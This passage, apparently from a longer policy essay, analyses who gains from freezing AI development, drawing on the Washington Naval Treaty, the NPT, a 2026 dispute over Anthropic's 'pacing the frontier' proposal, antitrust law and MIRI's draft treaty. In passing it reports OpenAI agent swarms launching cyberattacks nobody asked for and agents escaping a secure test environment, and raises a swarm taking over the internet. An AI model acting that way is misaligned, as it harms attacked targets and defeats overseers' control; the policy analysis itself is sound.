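The Washington Naval Treaty was close to a pure freeze between Japan and the United States. Japan could keep ships totalling 301,320 tons at the start, 60% of the 500,650 tons that the United States could keep, and their limits had the same ratio. Britain had the largest navy, at 580,450 tons, but agreed to the same limit as the United States, which allowed the United States to catch up.

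If the alternative to the treaty was a building race, the United States seems to have given up the most, because it had the best prospects of gaining from one. According to the U.S. Navy, a shipbuilding plan that President Wilson proposed in 1919 would have added more than 50 first-line vessels and taken the American fleet past the British one. But American voters had turned against Wilson's plans, and Congress was reluctant to pay for them. If the United States would not have built the ships anyway, it gave up very little and got its rivals to scrap some of theirs.

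Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, understood that a low ratio might still benefit Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he reasoned that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, and so would threaten Japan less. Japanese planners wanted at least 70% of American strength, but American planners refused to allow more than 60%. Katō accepted 60% on condition that Britain and the United States stopped strengthening their bases in the western Pacific.

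The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in that region despite its smaller fleet. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, written in April 1922, dismissed the argument over 60% or 70% as "merely a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, thought he had conceded little, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway.

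Many Japanese naval officers still hated the ratio. In a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, Roger Dingman describes how Vice Admiral Katō Kanji built up a faction that demanded at least 70%. At the 1930 London conference, Japan got 69.75% in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in the heavy cruisers that admirals on both sides thought essential. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted this because he expected that refusing would start a race Japan would lose. Six weeks after he got the treaty through Japan's Privy Council, a gunman shot him, and he died some months later.

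By 1935 Japan had stopped asking for a better ratio and wanted to replace the frozen ratio with a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the dispute partly to status, because years of negotiation had turned the ratios into a measure of how much each country mattered. A party that gains from a freeze can still reject it because of the rank it confirms.

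Ships were also only one source of national power. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was prime minister when Japan signed, wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on infrastructure and education. After the Second World War, some Japanese concluded that their country had prospered and gained relative strength while the limits lasted. The freeze on battleships didn't stop Japan from catching up in other ways, and may have helped by saving money.

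Meanwhile, navies began competing in other types of ships. The treaty limited aircraft carriers in the same 5 to 5 to 3 ratio as battleships, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a navy could have. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, so navies built cruisers up to both limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to restrict the smaller ships but failed because of a disagreement over cruisers.

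American admirals, who could no longer count on fortified bases across the Pacific, put more effort into long-range submarines and carrier aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the treaty limits and tight budgets made them more inventive and better able to fight the Pacific war. The treaty also prolonged British superiority at sea, but Britain gained rather little from this because it made British admirals more conservative and led them to rely too much on battleships.

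Scher and colleagues propose halting work on more capable general AI but allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A country that was behind in general AI might then try to catch up in robots, drones or anything else the rules left open. A freeze can hold everyone in their places only if it covers most of the areas in which laggards could have gained.

### Freeze and lock-in

A freeze is locked in when it has become very hard to reverse, so even a strict freeze is not locked in if the parties can end it. The naval treaty lasted nearly 15 years but was never locked in, because Japan was able to leave and did so.

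A freeze that ends on time harms rising parties less than it first seems to, because it can delay their catching up without preventing it. If the ban on A, B and C lasts five years and everyone then grows as before, B passes A after 7.3 years instead of 2.3. B's loss becomes permanent only if the ban never ends or if something changes while it lasts. For example, A might spend the five years buying up the chips that B would have needed.

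Most proposals for an international halt plan for it to end, because a permanent one would forgo too many of AI's benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a limit on computing power that governments raise each time the world meets an agreed condition. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a strong field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

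Those who gain from the freeze may help judge whether the world has met these conditions. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The two countries furthest ahead would therefore have the main say in when everyone else could try to overtake them.

A freeze is harder to end if hardware enforces it. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that block forbidden computations and whose rules can change only after all the participants, or a large fraction of them, cryptographically sign the change. No country could leave overnight. A country that could make its own chips might leave gradually by producing some without the mechanism, but the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage because it would give weaker countries a lasting say over how others use AI.

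The drawback is that if every participant has to sign any change to the rules, A alone could hold the world at 100 to 70 to 10 for as long as it wanted. The rules could instead expire unless everyone renewed them, but then B or C could end the freeze just as easily, so it wouldn't do much to prevent a dangerous race. Requiring a large majority avoids both extremes, although A could still block changes if it had enough allies.

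Even a strict freeze on capability can leave a follower closer to being able to overtake the leader, because other resources can keep growing. In Gan's scenario, both countries pause their research but keep accumulating chips. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

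Kokotajlo worries about the same build-up of chips because it would make any new race much faster. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he proposes that if the deal collapses, the parties should destroy the data centres they built after signing it, which would return them roughly to where they began. This would restore the old inequality in hardware but not in knowledge, because rivals would already have learned from the research that developers had spent years publishing.

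## What a freeze does for leading AI companies: the dispute of 2026

In 2026 several leading AI companies said that their industry should slow down, and critics accused them of trying to freeze a race they were winning. The companies proposed voluntary or legal slowdowns, which are not pivotal acts. No company used an AI to stop its rivals, and nobody lost a model or a data centre. But nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so this dispute is some of the best evidence available on how the leading companies might gain from a freeze.

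### From an option to a plan

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started the dispute on 4 June, when two of its executives, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the company had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion and had filed that week to go public.

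Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that he was glad Anthropic was asking such questions but wondered about its motives. He suggested that it might want a freeze so that it could catch up, or simply to keep its lead. He thought a freeze would certainly help Anthropic stay ahead in AI for businesses and might even increase its market share. He didn't explain how its share would grow, but one way is that customers waiting for a rival's better model would stop waiting.

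*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic warned that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. A leading company would set this condition whether it wanted to protect its lead or honestly believed that stopping alone was useless.

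In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Anthropic's higher share would fit it having the most to gain from a slowdown, but would also fit Anthropic's years of hiring people who worry about AI.

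Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the option into a plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

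His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and that the evaluators would confirm they had. He said explicitly that it did not mean halting training.

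His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected the idea because he thought it would give China an advantage. On 17 September, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since.

Anthropic's rivals would have had little reason to welcome a slowdown that only locked in Anthropic's lead. They may have shared Amodei's fears, or expected the leading companies to gain as a group at the expense of everyone smaller. Agreeing also required very little of them, and Musk's whole response was three words long.

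### How a slowdown could protect the leaders

One way is through the cost of obeying rules. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, replied to Amodei within hours in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). He argued that any regulation of this kind would grow more complex, because every incident adds a rule and nobody ever removes one. Big companies can afford the lawyers and compliance teams, but each new requirement makes it harder for anyone else to catch up.

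Rules can favor the leading company because much of the cost of complying with them is fixed. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year whatever a company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 10% for one that earns $500 million, and 100% for one that earns $50 million. The leader pays the same amount as the others but gains overall, because the cost keeps some future competitors from starting.

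Amodei had already answered this objection in a post on X that summer. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, citing SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He wanted pacing to work the same way, restraining only the very best models while others caught up. Pacing would then be a cap rather than a ban, and the leaders would lose some of their advantage.

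An exemption protects the smallest companies well but does less for a company that has just outgrown it. In the example, that company has to spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance. It is also more likely than a small start-up to threaten the leading companies' position.

Amodei's September essay is harder to reconcile with his post. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Both statements could be true if the leading companies kept their places relative to each other and lost ground only to challengers. But if a company promises challengers that they will catch up, it can't also promise its investors that it will keep all of its commercial advantage.

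Leading companies can also gain by helping to write the rules. Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, called Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so only its rivals would have to change how they work. Gold expects the leading companies to help write any such law because nobody else understands the technical details well enough.

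Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The journalist Timothy Noah raised this worry in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). He thought Trump was a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but he didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda". In his view, the company spreads fear to encourage rules that would in effect ban cheaper open-source models. Such a ban would be a much higher barrier than any compliance cost, because competitors couldn't pay to get past it.

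Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would restrain anyone. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside will eventually apply to join them, while matching those salaries would make evaluators depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. If he is right, every company would pay for inspections, but the inspections would least constrain the company with the closest ties to the inspectors.

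Karpf added that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose large fines. Amodei partly addressed this point in November, when he proposed that the law require evaluators at every leading company and that the government be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company.

Gold wanted a different law, one that would require any model a company offers to the public to have open weights. This means the company publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy. He said this would really slow things down, presumably because companies would spend less on models that their competitors could get for free. It would also help followers far more than leaders, making it a rare slowdown that would work against incumbents.

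Gold's proposal has an obvious gap because it would exempt models that a company keeps to itself, so a leader could avoid the law by not releasing its best model. Open weights are also useful only to people with enough chips to run them. Amodei had said in his post on X that open weights help a little but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most computing power, which includes the leading companies.

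### Joint pauses and antitrust law

Leading companies might also gain by agreeing not to compete. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If one stops alone, it saves $10 billion but loses customers worth, say, $15 billion, leaving it $5 billion worse off. If both stop, neither loses customers and each is $10 billion better off. Their customers keep paying the same prices, but the products stop improving.

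Two companies that sincerely feared their own technology would have the same incentives as two that wanted to collude. Each would want to slow down, but neither could do so on its own without falling behind, so both would ask for an agreement. An outsider can't tell from the request alone whether the companies are colluding or being careful.

A joint pause by AI companies could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, as Felstead explains. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

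Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry can't exempt itself by claiming that competition is harmful in its case.

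The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company can pause alone without legal trouble because there is no agreement, while a formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead also discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which is easier to defend in court.

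That scheme would also do much to preserve the companies' ranking. Normally a company that discovers a dangerous flaw loses time while its competitors overtake it, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. If every company stops together, the one that found the flaw keeps its place, which is good for safety and is also what the leading company would want.

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them. Less than a week later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that the four chief rivals publicly agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this gives subscribers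 less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

Officials were also wary of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and permission to coordinate. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'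 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks without an exemption.

Judging by the replies in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust specialists thought Congress should not create an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance or answer companies' questions about particular plans. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

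Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders companies to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. This would deal with collusion, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, but Gold and Karpf expect the leading companies to help write the law.

### Motives and costs

Amodei could gain a great deal from a slowdown and also be right that AI companies need one, so none of this settles whether the danger is real.

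Several of the critics accept this. Gold and Karpf both believe Amodei is sincere. Karpf also agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and mainly objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. Mueller wants some regulation of AI, and wants it soon. They dispute who should set the terms, and they could win that argument without making AI any safer.

A better test of the leader's motive is whether it ever makes sacrifices that its rivals do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counters that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it hurts its own interests, and that it is racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Karpf noted in September that Amodei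 was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei takes two positions that an incumbent trying to capture a regulator would normally oppose. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from being sued for harm.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a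 few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, thought the delay would achieve much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. About 95% of the delay therefore has no effect on when they arrive, presumably mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working and can apply what they learn to the pretraining that starts in January.

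The estimate is about when dangerous AI arrives and doesn't measure the delay's cost to Anthropic. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, some of them may go elsewhere, even if the underlying research is delayed by only three days. A slowdown can therefore be expensive for a leader and still do very little for safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may well hurt it more than the delay.

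### Training, release and internal use

A company that says it has stopped could mean that it has stopped training new models, releasing them, or using them itself. These kinds of stop have very different effects on who is ahead.

A leading AI company that stops training can keep selling its existing models and using them in its own research. It loses ground only if its rivals keep training. If every company stops, the one with the best model keeps the best product on the market for as long as the halt lasts.

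A leader that stops releasing models loses sales, but its staff can still use the new model while everyone else is stuck with older ones. Rivals also can't study the new model and copy what it does, which is one way followers keep up. If every company stopped releasing models but kept training them, the public would see a freeze while the companies kept racing in private.

Stopping internal use slows research most, now that AI does so much of the work of building AI. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic said it would try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout AI's takeover of AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.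 A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Anthropic delayed pretraining once, while the waiting period would apply to every new AI model, so the two are not quite comparable. Still, repeated 14-day periods without internal use have a far larger effect in this model than six weeks without pretraining. A leader that wanted to look restrained while giving up as little as possible would therefore offer to halt training or release and keep using its best models internally.

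A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The OpenAI model behind the cyberattacks that alarmed Amodei was internal, according to Mowshowitz, so keeping a model away from the public does not make it safe.

An internal-only model is the closest thing in this dispute to a retained system. The company has an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, which its customers and smaller competitors lack. It could gain this advantage without intending to, since it might hold the model back only out of fear of what releasing it would do.

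But a rival can still train an equally good model and keep it internal too. Such a model earns nothing directly, and a company with large revenues from older models, or with investors willing to wait, can afford to fund one for much longer than a challenger can. Even an unwritten, unenforced norm against releasing dangerous models could therefore favour rich incumbents.

### When rivals have no say

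Everyone who proposed pacing in 2026 needed somebody else's agreement. Within a week of Amodei's September essay, the president had rejected it, the chairman of the FTC had told people to be suspicious, and subscribers had sued. An executor that halted its rivals by force would face no such obstacles beforehand. It alone would decide which projects were dangerous, and it would count its own as safe. The complaint that the leader writes the rules would be much stronger against an executor than it was against Anthropic.

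The complaints about compliance costs and collusion would matter much less under a forcible halt. If AI development is forbidden outright, no company, large or small, can continue by hiring better lawyers. A forcible halt also doesn't involve rivals agreeing to compete less. OpenAI and Google might benefit from a joint slowdown, but a forcible halt by Anthropic would target them first. The dispute therefore gives some support to the claim that the executor of a halt gains, but little to the claim that other leading AI companies would gain too.

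We also can't tell from the dispute how large the executor's gain would be, because Anthropic and OpenAI each held back only their own work, while an executor would hold back everyone else's. Anthropic put off pretraining one model, and Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

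## What a freeze does to leading and lagging states

A company that expects a rival to overtake it can work harder, cut its prices or lobby for regulation. A state in that position can also attack its rival, so how much a leading or lagging state gains from a freeze depends partly on whether there would have been a war without one.

### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its opponent does, and can gain by bluffing. Another is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have a reason to break the deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers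 who would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to kill the other by stealth. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to leave him alone.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that several kinds of commitment problem lead to war in the same way, through a large and rapid shift in power. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore fight while it still expects to win.

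Suppose a leading state and a rising state both want something worth 100 in this decade and another 100 in the next. The leader has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance in the next decade. War destroys a tenth of the value, and the winner keeps the rest for good. If the leader attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 180 = 144, and the rising state's is 36.

If the leader waits, the rising state could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 from a war in the next decade, so it won't settle for less. The leader would then get at most 28. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 in this decade, the leader would get at most 128 in total, so it attacks.

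Both could do better by splitting the value 75 to 25 in each decade, which would give the leader 150 and the rising state 50 over the two decades. But in the second decade the rising state could expect 72 by fighting, so the leader knows it won't accept 25.

A freeze that keeps the leader's chance of winning at 80% solves this problem, because the rising state never becomes strong enough to demand more. The table shows what each side can expect over the two decades, with ranges that depend on who is better at bargaining.

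| Outcome | Leading state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in this decade | 144 | 36 |
| Freeze | 144 to 164 | 36 to 56 |
| Peaceful rise, no freeze | 90 to 110 | 90 to 110 |

The leader does at least as well under the freeze as it would in either alternative. The rising state gains up to 20 if the leader would otherwise have attacked, but loses about 54 if the leader would have let it rise in peace. At the midpoint of each range, the rising state should want the freeze only if it thinks the chance of an attack without one is above about 84%.

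The leader can't easily convince the lagging state that an attack is that likely, because a leader that wanted a freeze would threaten to attack whether or not it meant to do so. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

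The two states may not need a complete freeze. If something slowed the rising state so that the leader's chance of winning fell to 50% instead of 20%, the leader could count on at least 45 in the next decade. The rising state could then secure peace by conceding nearly everything in the current decade. The rising state would get about 45 to 55 in total, roughly what it would get under a freeze, but it would end up as the leader's equal.

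The theory explains why a declining state might attack, but such states often don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. A rising state that remembers these cases may reasonably bet that it won't be attacked.

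Rising states also start wars themselves, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states should never do this in Fearon's and Powell's models, because they gain by waiting. If rising states wait because they expect a better future, a freeze could make them less patient by taking that future away.

A halt by a single executor is more dangerous in this respect than a freeze that binds everyone. The executor is about to become much stronger than all its rivals, which puts them in the position of the declining state, even if they had been gaining on it. It can promise to use its AI only against other AI projects, but they couldn't enforce that promise afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about superintelligence and concludes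 that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The danger would be greatest just before the halt and would end if the halt succeeded, since the rivals could no longer win.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best precedent for dividing states permanently into haves and have-nots is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. China qualified by a little over two years, having first tested a bomb in October 1964. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, after the cutoff, so no state could rush to test a bomb and qualify.

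The five promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. All the other parties promised not to acquire any and to accept international inspections. In return they got two promises:

- Article IV recognises every party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties that are able to do so must help others with equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

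The promise in Article IV was easier to rely on than the one in Article VI, because a country can see whether anyone is selling it a reactor, while Article VI has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. States without nuclear weapons renounced them when they joined, but states that had them only agreed to negotiate about giving them up later. A rising state has the same kind of commitment problem, except that here the promise came from states that were already strong.

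The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) fixed which states could have nuclear weapons but not how many, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty fixed a ratio between the largest fleets. The combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. In 1991 the two countries agreed to limits that required each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT has disarmed.

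The have-nots had some leverage at first because the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they could have renewed it for fixed periods and demanded progress on disarmament at each renewal, but they extended it indefinitely. They can still complain at the conference that reviews the treaty every five years, but the haves no longer need their votes to keep it in force.

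India helped negotiate the treaty and then refused to sign it. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test, and the treaty's cut-off date permanently counted China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India. India objected that the treaty stopped weapons from spreading to new states but let the existing owners build as many as they liked, and it wanted obligations on both nuclear and non-nuclear states. Indian officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

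In terms of the earlier example, India was a rising state that correctly expected nobody to attack it. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998. Nuclear exporters responded to the first test by restricting their sales, but in 2008 they exempted India from their rules. The holdout can now import civilian nuclear technology, which is much of what Article IV offers, and still keep the kind of weapons that the other have-nots gave up.

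The usual defence of the NPT is that more nuclear states would have been worse for the have-nots too. Most countries have more to fear from their neighbours than from a distant superpower, and those neighbours are usually also have-nots. If one country in a region builds a bomb, others want one, and they may all end up paying for arsenals that leave them less safe. Have-nots made this argument too. Ireland, which had no bomb and no prospect of one, campaigned for such a treaty from the late 1950s, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution in 1961.

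President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because many countries could not afford a bomb or had an American promise of protection.

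The defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is much stronger for Ireland than for India. Ireland could not have built a nuclear weapon, so it gave up nothing and benefited from fewer states having them. India would have given up a weapon it was a few years from building. A freeze on AI would divide the lagging states in the same way. States close behind the leader would lose their chance to overtake it, a chance that most states far behind never had.

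West Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons and still became two of the world's largest economies. But a country that had to do without advanced AI might lose much of its future growth as well as a weapon, so a promise like Article IV would matter much more for AI.

### The agreement that MIRI drafted

The international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 takes its preamble and several procedures from the NPT. It bars every state from training a new AI above the limit, however advanced the state already is, so it has no equivalent of the NPT's 1967 cut-off. India's objection to the NPT would therefore not apply in its original form. The inequality is mostly in who owns the chips and who makes the decisions.

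People could keep using existing models but could not improve them much. The draft limits post-training, which is further training of a finished model, to 10^23 computing operations, a tenth of the limit for training a new one. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that higher limit. The draft does not require their owners to share them. When international officials test a model, other countries get no access to it unless the owner agrees.

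The rules on chips do more to preserve a lead. Each country would have 120 days to move all its large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Factories could make more chips under supervision, although the agreement's governing council could limit production to replacing old chips and a modest expansion. Nobody would have to give chips to anyone else, so the United States could keep roughly its starting share.

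Catching up in chipmaking would be harder still. Countries in the agreement could normally buy chips from each other, but every member of the council, at first just the United States and China, would have to consent to any sale of chipmaking equipment. The United States could block sales to China, and either could block sales to India. The draft also restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI chips. China's chip industry is behind Taiwan's, and it is unclear whether officials would count matching Taiwan as an advance.

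Scher and colleagues want strict rules on equipment because a country might join an agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Powell discusses a similar problem, in which states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A government that lets its rival have chip factories will face a stronger rival in the next negotiation, so it may refuse to sell them at any price.

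#### The United States and China

China would gain the most in status. It is behind in both models and chips, but it would immediately have the same veto as the United States over policy, budgets and amendments. That is close to the equality that Japan never won in the naval talks.

The United States may lose less than it appears to by giving up the chance to extend its lead in models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint freeze stops China from catching up and possibly pulling ahead.

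The two countries would also have privileges that no other country would have. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, anywhere in the world, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The agreement's technical staff would have to give both governments everything they learned.

Inspecting a suspicious site would require the council's unanimous approval, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. The two would have to rely mainly on routine monitoring and their own intelligence agencies to catch each other. Brazil could not block an inspection on its own territory and would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

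#### Third countries

Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Any amendment the council agreed on would take effect for everyone, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. The council could admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect states with enough leverage to negotiate for seats. Council members would also pay the whole regular budget, so poorer countries would not have to fund their own inspections.

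A country that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. It could still rent monitored chips abroad, unless the members forbade that too. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

A country that wanted to leave the freeze would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing country give up its reactors. The same exit rule would apply to the United States and China, but it would be much harder to enforce against either of them. UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT, even though it was small and poor.

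The draft has no real counterpart to the promises in Articles IV and VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure, but none of the fifteen articles specifies how much anyone would get. Scher and colleagues also describe conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions, but the articles give the agreement unlimited duration. A lagging state negotiating over this text would have good reason to ask for both promises in the articles, with dates.

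These terms would make the authority of the United States and China more equal, keep the gap between their models from growing, and preserve most of the American lead in chips. Their lead over everyone else would last longest. Scher and colleagues think the next closest competitor would need a couple of years to catch up if only the United States and China stopped. Under the full agreement, it would stay behind for as long as the council chose.

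### Mutual sabotage

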